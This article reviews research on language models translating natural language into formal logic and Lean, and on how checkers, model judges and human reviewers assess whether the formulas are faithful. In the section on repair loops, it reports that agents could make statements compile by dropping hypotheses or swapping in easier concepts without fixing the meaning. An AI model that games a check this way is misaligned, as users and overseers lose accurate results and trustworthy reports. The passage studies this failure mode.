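# Human review of formal logic that AI has translated from natural language

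## What does a translation into formal logic contain, and what does a checker certify?

Formal logic consists of artificial languages with exact rules. A grammar defines which strings of symbols are sentences, and a semantics defines when each sentence is true. English has no such rules, so anyone who wants a computer to check a requirement, an argument or a mathematical proof must first restate it in a formal language. Doing this by hand is slow. Weng, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* that the formal proof of the four colour theorem took nearly five years, and that of Kepler's conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took more than ten.

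Language models now do much of this writing. The automatic translation of natural language into a formal language is called autoformalisation. It produces a formal artefact, which may be a formula, a set of rules, a theorem statement, a proof, or a specification (a formal statement of what a system or program must do). A checker is a program that accepts or rejects such an artefact by fixed rules. No checker can determine whether the artefact means what the writer of the English text meant. A person has to judge that, and that person may not be able to read logic.

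*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on this kind of translation. Its definition of the task requires the formal expression to be equivalent in meaning to the informal one, according to some criterion E. Because E involves the meaning of ordinary language, projects in practice use a substitute, a validation criterion V that someone can apply, and a translation can satisfy V without satisfying E.

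### One requirement, step by step

*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a command for a mobile robot as its running example: "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The target language, Signal Temporal Logic, is one of the temporal logics, which express statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens.

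The translator first chooses a vocabulary. The symbols A, B and C are enough here, one for each region of the floor. This vocabulary has no symbol for the robot's speed or for a second robot, so no formula written in it can refer to either.

Each symbol then needs a meaning, and so does each time step. A should be true whenever the robot is in region A. "In" must be defined in terms of measurements, because in this logic a symbol is true when some function of the measured signals is greater than zero. If that function is the robot's distance inside the border, a robot standing exactly on the line is not in A. Time advances in whole steps, and "within 10 seconds" becomes the interval [0,10], which is correct only if each step lasts one second.

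The operators F and G express the timing. F[0,10] B means that the robot is in B at some moment in the interval. G[0,10] ¬A means that the robot is outside A at every moment in the interval. (¬ stands for "not", ∧ for "and", and ∨ for "or".) So "reach" becomes F, and "avoid" becomes G with a negation.

What remains is the logical structure, and here the English does not decide. "While avoiding A" can belong to "reach C" alone or to the whole choice between B and C:

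Narrow reading: `F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)`

Wide reading: `F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A`

Suppose the robot drives through A at second 3 and arrives in B at second 6. The narrow formula is true of this run because reaching B is enough, but the wide formula is false. Fushimi and colleagues point out that a planner using the narrow formula may accept such a route, while one using the wide formula must reject it; each planner would be correct by its own formula.

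The speaker may also have meant that the robot must keep out of A only until it reaches C. Suppose the robot reaches C at second 4 without touching A, never visits B, and leaves through A at second 8. This run satisfies that reading, but both formulas are false of it because G[0,10] forbids A for the whole ten seconds. The reading needs a formula with the operator U, for "until": (¬A) U[0,10] C. A reviewer who only compares the two candidates above and picks the better one will not discover this reading.

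### What the formula leaves out

The names of the symbols in a formula are only a hint to the reader. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B" and the formula Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B). Renaming the symbols gives P₁(c₁) ∧ P₂(c₂) ∧ R(c₁, c₂), which is logically the same formula but no longer shows the reader that it is about cubes.

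A full translation, on their account, therefore contains more than the formula. It also includes a signature, which lists the symbols; a labelling, which gives each symbol's intended meaning in natural language; and a background theory, which holds assumptions about the domain, such as that nothing is both a cube and a tetrahedron. A reader can recover the signature from the formula but not the labelling or the theory, and the most common version of the task in the literature requires neither.

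How finely the vocabulary cuts the world also matters. For "Every student passed some exam" one can write

`∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))`

or, word for word: for every x, if x is a student, then there is a y such that y is an exam and x passed y. One can also write ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)), which is shorter, but the exam has vanished inside a predicate and no later sentence can mention which exam it was. A version with grades treats a pass as a sufficient grade in some exam. Brunello and colleagues regard all three as correct and as suited to different uses. (All three also allow different students to pass different exams. A speaker who meant one particular exam that everybody passed needs yet another formula, with "there is a y" in front.)

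### Solvers, model checkers and proof assistants

A solver's basic task is to determine whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values to its symbols makes it true. Other questions about formulas reduce to satisfiability. Two formulas are equivalent if no assignment makes one true and the other false. A conclusion follows from its premises if no assignment makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Some questions are too hard for the solver, and it stops without an answer.

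The system in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses equivalence checking to find ambiguity. It formalised each of 64 requirements for a haemodialysis machine five times, compared the versions with a solver, and flagged 12 requirements as ambiguous. One recurring cause was overlapping ranges. Two requirements set air-detection thresholds for "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", which leaves open what applies at exactly 200. After a clarification step, the versions of every requirement agreed. This agreement is evidence that the new wording leads the translator to a single formula, but the solver did not check whether that formula puts 200 in the range the writers intended.

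An equivalence check can also show that an apparent ambiguity makes no difference. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) gives "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as a sentence whose bracketing a person has to settle. But the two obvious bracketings, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a), are equivalent, because if a holds up to some moment and always from then on, it always holds.

A model checker takes a formula in temporal logic together with an abstract model of a system, such as a hardware design. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis, whose papers of 1981 founded the method, describe the output in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*. The program determines whether the model satisfies the formula and, if not, produces a counterexample, an execution in which the violation occurs. Cosler and colleagues supply a typical formula, for two processes that share a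 resource:

`G(r₀ → F g₀) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G ¬(g₀ ∧ g₁)`

The specification requires that whenever either of the two processes requests the resource (r), it eventually receives a grant (g), and that the two never hold grants at the same time. A positive verdict covers every run of the model, but not the physical chip, which may differ from the model. The verdict can also be uninformative. In a model where neither process ever makes a request, both clauses about requests are vacuously true, meaning that they hold only because their conditions can never be met.

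A proof assistant is a language for writing theorems and proofs, with a built-in checker. Isabelle and Lean are two examples. Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems is called Mathlib. In Lean, a person or a language model usually writes a proof with tactics, which are commands that work out the detailed steps. Each tactic produces a proof term, an explicit record of the reasoning in Lean's core language. A small program called the kernel, which only checks proof terms, then checks it. The Lean reference manual explains that, because of this check, a bug in a tactic does not make Lean accept an invalid proof.

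The checker takes the theorem statement as an input. Mensfelt and colleagues reproduce a well-known statement from 2022, which Codex, a language model for code, wrote in Isabelle. The original olympiad problem was to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. The formal version declares f as a function from `nat` to `nat`, assumes the equation for all n, and ends with `shows False`, meaning that the assumption leads to a contradiction. This is a good translation, and it depends heavily on the word `nat`. If `nat` were replaced with the real numbers, the statement would be false, because f(x) = x + 993.5 satisfies the equation. If it were replaced with all the integers, the statement would be provable and the checker would accept the proof, but it would be a different theorem.

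The Lean manual recommends an additional tool, the comparator, for high-risk cases such as paid proof competitions and "unaligned AI". A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. The tool then replays the submitted proof and checks that it proves that exact statement, not one that merely looks similar. It doesn't check whether the trusted statement is a correct translation of the natural-language original.

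### From intention to claim

These steps form a chain. Someone puts an intention into words, a person or a model translates the words into a formula, a checker confirms a proof or returns a verdict, and someone uses that result to make a claim about the world. The robot command shows where each step can go wrong.

| Link | What can go wrong | What examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to text | The speaker wants A avoided on both routes but writes a sentence that can also mean one route | The speaker |
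| Text to formula | The avoidance clause attaches to the wrong phrase; a time step is not a second | A person, with partial help from machines |
| Formula to proof or verdict | A step is invalid; the analysis misses a run | **The checker** |
| Proof to claim about the world | The floor plan is out of date; the wheels slip; a sensor misreads the position | Measurement, tests, engineering judgement |

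A machine can settle whether a proof establishes a formula, but not whether the formula correctly translates the text. It can reject an ill-formed formula, detect a contradiction or compare rival versions, but none of these checks tests the formula against the text. Weng and colleagues note that even a statement that compiles in a proof assistant may be a wrong translation.

### Sound, complete and faithful

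*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact account of what a translation from text to formula should preserve. It treats the intended meaning of a text as a set of behaviours. For a program, a behaviour is a pair of an input and an output, and the intended set contains the pairs that the user wants. A formula also defines a set, which contains the pairs that make it true. A solver can compare the sets of two formulas, but it cannot compare a formula's set with the intended one, because only the user knows what that is.

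A formula is sound if its set lies inside the intended set, so that it admits only intended behaviour. It is complete if the intended set lies inside its own, so that it admits all intended behaviour. A faithful translation is both. (Logicians also use "sound" of a whole proof system that never proves a falsehood. A theorem can have a flawless proof in a sound system and still be an unsound rendering of somebody's intention.)

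Their example is the task of writing a program that takes a list of numbers and returns the largest position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, counting positions from 0, or −1 if there is no such position. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the right answer is 1, because 0 is smaller than 6. When asked for a formal specification, the language model Qwen3.6-Flash produced the correct formula in 5 of 30 attempts. In 8 others it produced a formula that accepts the right answer on every list but also accepts −1 on lists that do contain such a position. This more common formula is complete but unsound, so it accepts a faulty program that stops its search one position too early and returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3].

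A formula can just as easily have the opposite defect and reject correct answers. One that requires the answer to be a position with a drop, and no drop after it, accepts no wrong answers, but it rejects −1, the correct answer for a list that only rises. This formula is sound but incomplete, and a correct program would fail against it. The formula "the answer is −1" is neither sound nor complete.

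In the robot command, every run that satisfies the wide formula also satisfies the narrow one, but not the reverse. If the speaker wanted A avoided on both routes, the narrow formula is complete but unsound. If the speaker cared about A only on the way to C, the wide formula is sound but incomplete. The formulas are the same in both cases, so inspecting them without knowing the speaker's intention can't show which one is correct.

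The definition assumes that the user has already decided what they want in every possible case. Most people who write "reach C while avoiding A" have not thought about whether avoiding A still matters after reaching C, so during review they partly discover their intention and partly form it.

### Older criteria of a good translation

Philosophers of logic encountered this problem well before language models were used for translation. Students translate English into formulas in every introductory logic course, and the textbooks tend to treat this skill as a knack. *Adequate formalization* (Baumgartner and Lampert, 2008) examines two criteria that students could use instead.

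On the truth-condition criterion, a formula is correct if it is true in exactly the circumstances in which the sentence is true. Dai and colleagues' definition is similar but refers to behaviours instead of circumstances. There are infinitely many circumstances, so nobody can check them one by one, but the philosopher Georg Brun proposed comparing descriptions of whole classes of them. For example, "All animals have a head" becomes ∀x (F(x) → G(x)), where F stands for "is an animal" and G for "has a head". Without listing circumstances, a reader can see that the sentence and the formula are both false exactly when at least one animal has no head.

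Under the inferential criterion, a formula is correct if every formally valid argument in which it occurs is also valid by ordinary judgement. Baumgartner and Lampert object that every formula has infinitely many consequences, so the test can refute a translation but never confirm one. They also object that testing one formula requires formulas for the other sentences in the argument, which have not been shown to be correct either.

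Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda nevertheless argued, in *Criteria for logical formalization* (2013), that inference is a better basis than truth conditions for judging formalizations. In later work, which Reinmuth discusses at length in *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization* (2020), they accept a test on a limited sample of arguments. They add that the better of two reliable formulas is the one that makes more of the intuitively good arguments formally valid.

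An argument traditionally attributed to Augustus De Morgan shows why this is useful. All horses are animals, so anything that is a horse's head is also an animal's head. If "is a head of a horse" gets a single symbol and "is a head of an animal" another, the formula for the conclusion looks harmless, but the argument is no longer valid, because "horse" is hidden inside a larger predicate, as "exam" was in PassedSomeExam. With separate symbols for "horse", "animal" and "is a head of", the argument is valid. The criteria still do not always determine which formula is better. Reinmuth reports Brun's view that truth conditions cannot distinguish the usual formula for De Morgan's conclusion from a formula that would more naturally render "every horse that has a head is an animal that has a head".

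A translation can also preserve an inference and still be wrong. From "all squares have four sides" and "all four-sided things are shapes" it follows that all squares are shapes, and a theorem prover will confirm this from the obvious formulas. If all three conditionals are reversed, they mean that all four-sided things are squares, all shapes have four sides, and all shapes are squares. All three translations are now wrong, but the argument is still valid. Brunello and colleagues count this possibility among the known weaknesses of benchmarks that score a translation by whether the expected conclusion follows.

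Baumgartner and Lampert conclude that formalisation shows the structure of informal reasoning but cannot be used to judge its validity, because writing the formula already requires an informal judgement about meaning. Peregrin and Svoboda think this account of formalisation creates more problems than it solves. The dispute changes little for someone reviewing a translation, since on either view a person's understanding of the English comes in before the checker runs.

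### From semantic parsing to language models

Attempts to mechanise the translation are about as old as artificial intelligence. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s used logic to represent knowledge and model language, and their work led to semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal representations of meaning. The logician Richard Montague defined an exact procedure for translating a fragment of English with only about three dozen basic expressions. From 2014 Cezary Kaliszyk and colleagues treated the formalisation of mathematics as a translation problem, and Mensfelt and colleagues trace the word "autoformalization" to a 2018 paper by Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban. In 2020 Christian Szegedy included in the definition that a machine can verify the output. In 2022 Wu and colleagues showed that Codex could translate ordinary mathematical prose into usable Isabelle statements. A year later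 Cosler and colleagues tested Codex on 36 sentences that five experts had chosen because they were hard to translate into temporal logic, and it got 44.4% of them right at the first attempt.

Some systems now keep several readings of a sentence and rank them, rather than returning a single formula. Others formalise a text repeatedly and use a solver to compare the results, and Dai and colleagues have a model formalise the same task in two purpose-built languages. Models have become good at translating plain requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they often succeeded within a few attempts when the text had a clear trigger, response and time span, and every model had a perfect score on one requirement that the benchmark rated hard. They had much more trouble with permission, exclusion and who does what, even in short and simple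 sentences. On one requirement, the models often wrote the "if-then" in the wrong direction, which still produces a well-formed formula.

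## How often does an accepted formula say something other than what was meant?

Until recently, one capable translation system was wrong in close to a third of the Lean statements that the checker accepted. The newest models seem to do much better, although their errors are harder to measure. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis. The systems translated each theorem statement into Lean and left the proof blank. Such a statement compiles if Lean can parse it and its types fit together.

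The widest gap appeared with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2 and could look up names in Mathlib, ask a specialised translator for a draft, and read Lean's error messages. Its statements compiled in 87.2% of cases, but only 57.7% also passed a test of meaning. The difference is 67 statements, or 29.5 percentage points. (The first version of the study, from June 2026, used 400 entries and reported 89.5% and 60.5%.)

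Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each compare the textbook sentence with the Lean statement and grade how closely the meanings match, from 0 to 10. A translation passes if it compiles and both grades are at least 9, which allows a tiny mismatch but not a noticeably stronger or weaker claim. The second judge adds little, since Gemini rejected only 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 passed. GPT-5.2 was also grading its own output, because it wrote the agent's translations.

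Three reviewers with graduate training in mathematics or computer science graded all 67 statements in the 29.5-point gap. A majority found 54 of them wrong and 13 faithful, so confirmed errors account for 23.8 of those points. Reviewers also checked 116 translations that the two judges had passed, some from this agent and some from the theorem-proving system Aristotle, and confirmed 111 as faithful. Zhang and colleagues estimate from these audits that 30% of the agent's compiling statements were unfaithful, compared with 11% of Aristotle's.

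The reviewers often disagreed. One considered 22 of the 67 rejected statements faithful, another considered 18 faithful, and the third graded 62 and considered only 8 faithful. On a nearly identical set of 69 rejected statements, pairs of reviewers agreed on 70% to 75%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.27. Kappa tends to be low when most items fall into one class, as they did here. All three reviewers graded 44 of the Aristotle translations that had passed the judges, and they unanimously accepted only 32.

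Some of this is carelessness, and some is a real question of what a translation has to contain. One exercise asks for a proof that the map sending x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism, meaning that it respects the group operation and never sends two different elements to the same place. The Lean statement covers only injectivity, because the map is given a Mathlib type that already guarantees it is a homomorphism. Both models gave this translation 10, while the reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6. In other cases the majority was mistaken, and Lean checks later showed that it had accepted at least three unfaithful statements. One of them omitted the condition a ≤ b and was false without it.

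### What changes when the translators improve

In October 2026 the same team gave the 227 statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. Their translations compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations of 83.3% of the statements. It had accepted only 20.7% of its own translations when it translated without tools. The judge rejected 54 of the new translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and found only 4 translation errors. They attributed 32 rejections to errors by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and 7 to a mixture of both.

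This result needs some caution because Opus 5.5 was reviewing its own translations, the review procedure had missed about one in six errors that people had confirmed in the older material, and nobody checked the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. But part of the evidence against the judge doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine pairs of translations, the judge accepted one and rejected the other, but Lean proved the two statements equivalent. The translations in one of these pairs were identical word for word and had received grades of 10 and 2.

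A short calculation explains why a judge that was useful for the older systems is much less so for the new ones. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge lets through, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Then the share of rejections that point to a real error is

`e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)`

If m and f are both 10% and 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of rejections are justified. If only 1% of the translations are wrong, just 8% of rejections are justified, so someone who rechecks every rejected translation will mostly be rechecking correct ones. Few of the accepted translations are wrong under the same assumptions, about 4.5% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. These figures depend on the judge spotting the rare errors of a strong translator as easily as the frequent errors of a weak one, which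 nobody has shown.

### Repairing a statement until it compiles

Zhang and colleagues also ran their agent with every combination of its three tools to see which produced the gap. Access to Lean's error messages made by far the largest difference. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 as faithful. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number of statements judged faithful nearly tripled, but the number that compiled and were judged unfaithful rose from 9 to 76.

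This happened because Lean's messages concern grammar, names and types, and a run stopped as soon as the statement compiled. The agent's prompt included an instruction to check the meaning too, but nothing enforced it. An agent could therefore pass by removing a troublesome hypothesis or replacing a difficult concept with an easier one, without repairing the original statement.

Longer repairs were less likely to produce a statement that passed the judges. Among runs with access to error messages, 82.9% of those that ended within two steps produced a passing statement, against 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. Difficult statements need more steps anyway, so the repairs may not have caused the errors. Still, the number of steps is easy to record, and a reviewer with limited time could start with the longest runs.

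### Specifications that people wrote

People make errors of this kind too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. A system first writes its own specification from the English and proves it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave these tasks to agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Whenever an agent could not prove the two specifications equivalent, it had to say whether the reference was wrong, its own specification was wrong, or both were defensible readings of the description.

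Based on Claude's runs, the audit marked 80 of the 161 references as wrong. Sosso and colleagues sent every finding to the people who had made CLEVER, and they accepted all 80. The review wasn't blind, since they saw the argument for each flag, but many of the arguments are counterexamples that anyone can check. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts weren't used to compile the list, together flagged the reference in 77 of 81 defective tasks (the 80, and one where a shared helper function was faulty). They also flagged 8 references that the audit considered sound. Feng and colleagues had earlier used automatic testing to look for defects in CLEVER, and flagged 18.

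Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the bad reference specifications. On 34 of the 81 defective tasks, Claude wrote a program and proved that it satisfied the specification. Lean accepted the specification, program and proof, even though the specification did not describe the task.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested how seeing a faulty program affects the specification a model writes. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 903 of the programs gave wrong answers. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro the problem text and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and had each model write a specification for it. A verifier, Frama-C, then checked the program against the specification. A faulty program should fail this check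 if the specification is faithful.

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the first one. Four different specifications are possible:

| Specification | Verdict on the faulty program | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | Fails | Correct |
| The result is the last number in the list | Fails | Wrong |
| The result is in the list | Passes | Too weak |
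| The result is the first number in the list | Passes | Misled by the program |

Wang and colleagues sorted the real specifications into these classes by running each one on up to 40 of the contest's test cases and counting how often it rejected wrong answers and accepted right ones. They set the cut-off values by comparison with human judgements. The classes are approximate because tests can't cover every input. Some specifications for faulty programs passed verification because they were too weak, and others because they reproduced the fault. A two-stage method, in which the model first works out the expected behaviour from the problem text alone, did not fully fix this. HoarePrompt, an existing method that reasons about a program's states in ordinary English without proving anything, was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

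For correct programs, giving the model the problem text along with the code did not raise the share of specifications that passed verification. A model can write a specification that verifies without making much use of the requirement, so verification is weaker evidence that a specification says what was meant when its author could see the program.

### Wrong translations and sentences with several readings

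When a formula differs from the reference, one of the two may be wrong, or the sentence may be ambiguous. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) separated errors from ambiguity by hand in two widely used collections of English sentences paired with formulas in first-order logic. FOLIO consists of short stories, each with a conclusion to be tested against it. GPT-4 generated the sentence-formula pairs in MALLS, whose creators described the test set as human-checked. Two reviewers with training in mathematics and logic examined 275 examples from FOLIO and 100 from the MALLS test set. They called a sentence ambiguous if it allowed several defensible, non-equivalent formulas even with the vocabulary fixed.

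| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 42.5% | 42% |
| of these, ill-formed | 10.5% | 3% |
| of these, well-formed with the wrong meaning | 32.0% | 39% |
| Ambiguous sentence | 17.8% | 51% |
| Ambiguous sentence and wrong formula | 13.5% | 19% |

Even without the ambiguous sentences, 80 of the remaining 226 formulas in FOLIO are wrong, as are 23 of the remaining 49 in MALLS. The reviewers did not count an unusual style as an error if the story used it consistently. For example, FOLIO treats "school events" as the name of a single object, where a logician would write a predicate that applies to many events. As a control, the reviewers examined 213 student formulas that an automatic tool had already validated. They found no wrong formulas, and 8.4% of the sentences were ambiguous.

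Before discussion, the two reviewers disagreed about correctness in 9.1% of the FOLIO examples and 7% of the MALLS examples, and about ambiguity in 10.2% and 13%, respectively.

Correcting the reference formulas changed the apparent ability of the models that people test on them. The scores below give the percentage of translations that were logically equivalent to the reference:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
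|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B-it | 50.9 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 68.0 |

The strongest of the three models gained the most, probably because more of its correct answers had been marked wrong under the old references. On unambiguous sentences alone, Gemma reached 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS. Some of the gain may also come from the vocabulary given to the models with each sentence, which Brunello and colleagues corrected along with the references.

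CLEVER contains the same mixture. Besides the 80 wrong references, the audit found 13 tasks where the reference was defensible but so was another reading. In two of them, the reference allows the output list in any order, while Claude's specification requires the input order. Another task is to find a root of a polynomial. There is no mention of approximation in the English, but the reference accepts an approximate root, while every specification Claude wrote required an exact one. Claude's reading is natural, but it cannot be satisfied here because the output must be a rational number, and x³ + 2 has a real root but no rational one.

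Whether a formula is an error or a defensible interpretation is partly a matter of judgment. GPT-5.4 classified 5 of the 13 defensible references as bugs. Sosso and colleagues list the reference for a task on swapping upper and lower case as an error, yet their discussion calls it an uncommon but defensible reading. That reference only requires each output letter to have the opposite case of the input letter, so "abc" may become "XYZ".

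Sometimes an author writes something other than what they meant. Of the 227 textbook statements in *Beyond Compilation*, 18 were defective, and nine of these were false as printed. One exercise puts a condition on the space X that should be on the space Y. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both translated it literally, and the judge gave one translation a 4 and the other a 10, although they were essentially the same. For three other false statements, Opus added the missing condition and Astra did not. The judge rejected the repairs and gave the literal versions full marks, but on a fourth statement it did the reverse. A silent repair may well be what the author wanted, but the author should be told about it.

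### Other things that change the formula

*Beyond Compilation* and the CLEVER audit both varied the conditions around the source text, and the formulas changed too. When Zhang and colleagues added a search tool to an agent that already had error messages, 30 statements that had failed the judges now passed, and 25 that had passed now failed. Neither study paraphrased its source texts, so they do not show how much a translation would change if the text were reworded without changing its meaning.

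Sosso and colleagues tried two sets of instructions with the same task descriptions, adding extra guidance, examples and test cases to the second. They sorted the outcomes into five classes, such as "equivalent to the reference" and "defensible but different". Agreement between the classes under the two sets (kappa) was 0.64 for Claude, 0.68 for GPT-5.4 and 0.48 for Kimi. The second set reduced the number of Claude's specifications with errors of their own from 10 to 2, but raised the number of defensible readings that differed from the reference from 22 to 31.

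When a text leaves a choice open, the reading also depends on which model translates it. With the simpler instructions, Claude's defensible alternatives were usually stricter than the reference (15 stricter, 1 looser), while GPT-5.4's were usually looser (4 stricter, 12 looser). Asking for all the readings did not solve the problem. Claude wrote 290 candidates for 105 tasks, and only 15 of them, for 11 tasks, matched the reference.

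### What each way of scoring can miss

All these percentages depend on how faithfulness is judged. One method compares the translation with a reference formula, which in Lean means searching for a proof that each implies the other. BEq, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, does this with a limited search, and Poiroux and colleagues refined it into BEq+ the same year. A proof of equivalence is strong evidence, but a failed search may only mean that the proof was hard to find. Even a proof doesn't establish that the translation is faithful to the text if the reference is wrong or is only one of several good ones.

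Equivalence can also be too easy to prove. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, because each trivially implies the other. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes", but neither is a translation of the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore required the proof in each direction of their Lean checks to use the statement it started from. Even so, they treat a checked equivalence as support for a translation, not as proof that it has the same meaning as the English.

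CLEVER's equivalence test has a related weakness. With f for a program, x for an input, and P and Q for the two specifications, it has the form

`∀f ((∀x P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x Q(f, x)))`

or, in words: every program that satisfies P on all inputs satisfies Q on all inputs, and the reverse. Suppose P and Q each contain a slip that makes them impossible to satisfy on the empty list. Then no program satisfies either of them on all inputs, and the equivalence holds no matter what they require of other lists. Claude proved two such equivalences. Comparing the specifications input by input would prevent this, as would asking for a program that satisfies each of them.

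Human labels are the usual standard for testing the other methods. Poiroux and colleagues validated BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 pairs of statements that people had labelled. But a label's accuracy depends on how well the person read the statements, and the reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* disagreed on at least a quarter of the difficult cases.

Model judges need no reference and do not tire, but their verdicts are erratic. The review did not count 50 of the rejections as translation errors. When GPT-5.2 graded these five more times, it upheld 37 by majority. Giving it the relevant Mathlib definitions did not help. Of 16 translations that people considered faithful but the judges had rejected, it accepted the same 8 with and without the definitions. Some of its reasons were false. For example, it claimed that a product of permutations was the inverse of a particular permutation,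 when Lean can show by computation that the product equals that permutation itself.

A judge's flags can still help people choose which formulas to review first. Gemma marked only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO as wrong. When Brunello and colleagues had reviewers start with the formulas that the model flagged, the collection reached 90% accuracy after people had reviewed about 20% of the examples. Without the flags, they would have had to review more than 76%. Over 40% of the formulas in that collection were wrong, however, and by the calculation above, flags become less informative as errors become rarer.

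### Kinds of error

Most of the wrong formulas follow a few patterns. In the table, r stands for a program's output, and the examples are simplified.

| Error | Intended | Written | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator precedence | `SameLength ∧ (Sorted → Unchanged)` | `SameLength ∧ Sorted → Unchanged` | Any output of the wrong length is acceptable |
| "And" in place of "if" | `p > 0 → r = n mod p` | `p > 0 ∧ r = n mod p` | No output is acceptable when p is 0 |
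| Wrong quantifier | `∀x (File(x) → Closed(x))` | `∃x (File(x) ∧ Closed(x))` | One closed file is enough |
| Missing condition | `∃a ∃b (a > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ Even(a) ∧ Even(b) ∧ a + b = n)` | `∃a ∃b (Even(a) ∧ Even(b) ∧ a + b = n)` | 2 counts as a sum of two positive even numbers, because 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Vacuous truth | `∀n (n > 0 → Q(n))` | `∀n (n < 0 → Q(n))`, with n a natural number | The formula is true for any Q whatever |

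In Lean, "and" takes precedence over "if", just as multiplication takes precedence over addition in arithmetic, so the formula in the first row means "if the length is the same and the list is sorted, then the list is unchanged". An output of the wrong length makes the condition false, which makes the whole formula true. Twelve of CLEVER's references were missing a pair of brackets in this way. One of them required a sum to be both odd and even as a result.

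Confusing "and" with "if" was even more common, with 15 cases. The writer means the requirement to apply only to sensible inputs, but writes a formula that requires the input to be sensible. A program cannot control its input, so no program can satisfy such a specification when the input is not sensible. Together with other slips in Lean notation, these two patterns account for 48 of the 80 wrong references.

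In the largest group, with 21 cases, the error is in the task the reference describes, not in the notation. One reference specifies the smallest prime where the English specifies the largest, and another shifts letters in the wrong direction, so that it decrypts where it should encrypt. Such a formula may be logically sound, and even a reader who knows Lean well can't notice the error without the English text beside it.

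Claude's specifications had almost none of the notational errors. When Claude made a mistake, it usually left out a requirement or misstated the relation between input and output. A checklist of notational traps would have caught most of the mistakes that people made in CLEVER. The numbers are small, but they suggest that such a checklist would catch a smaller share of the mistakes in specifications written by a model.

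Conditions that are always true can be hard to see even for an expert. One textbook statement in *Beyond Compilation* concerns a function g and closed paths, or loops. It requires that g turn every loop in a region into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's Lean version says that for every loop there exists some loop that can shrink to a point. Such a loop always exists, since a path that stays where it is will do. The condition mentions every loop and then makes no use of it:

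Intended: `∀γ Shrinkable(g(γ))`

Written: `∀γ ∃γ₀ Shrinkable(γ₀)`

In this case, both judges and all three reviewers noticed. Other translations were cruder and used the constant `True` in place of a concept that the system could not express.

How likely an error is to surface later depends on whether it makes the specification too strict or too loose. A specification that is too strict (incomplete, in the previous section's terms) tends to be noticed because no program satisfies it, while one that is too loose (unsound) causes no trouble in later steps. In CLEVER, Claude proved a program correct against the faulty reference in 13 of the 17 tasks where the error left out a requirement or made it trivial, and in 21 of the 64 tasks with other errors. Whether each error made the specification too strict or too loose is inferred from its type, and the numbers are small, but the pattern was similar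 for GPT-5.4.

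## How well do people judge formal specifications by reading them?

People are better at recognising a correct specification than at catching a wrong one. In the two experiments that tested this most directly, readers missed about half or more of the faulty specifications, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Neither experiment used Lean, and only one used text written by a language model.

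### The capture-the-flag experiment

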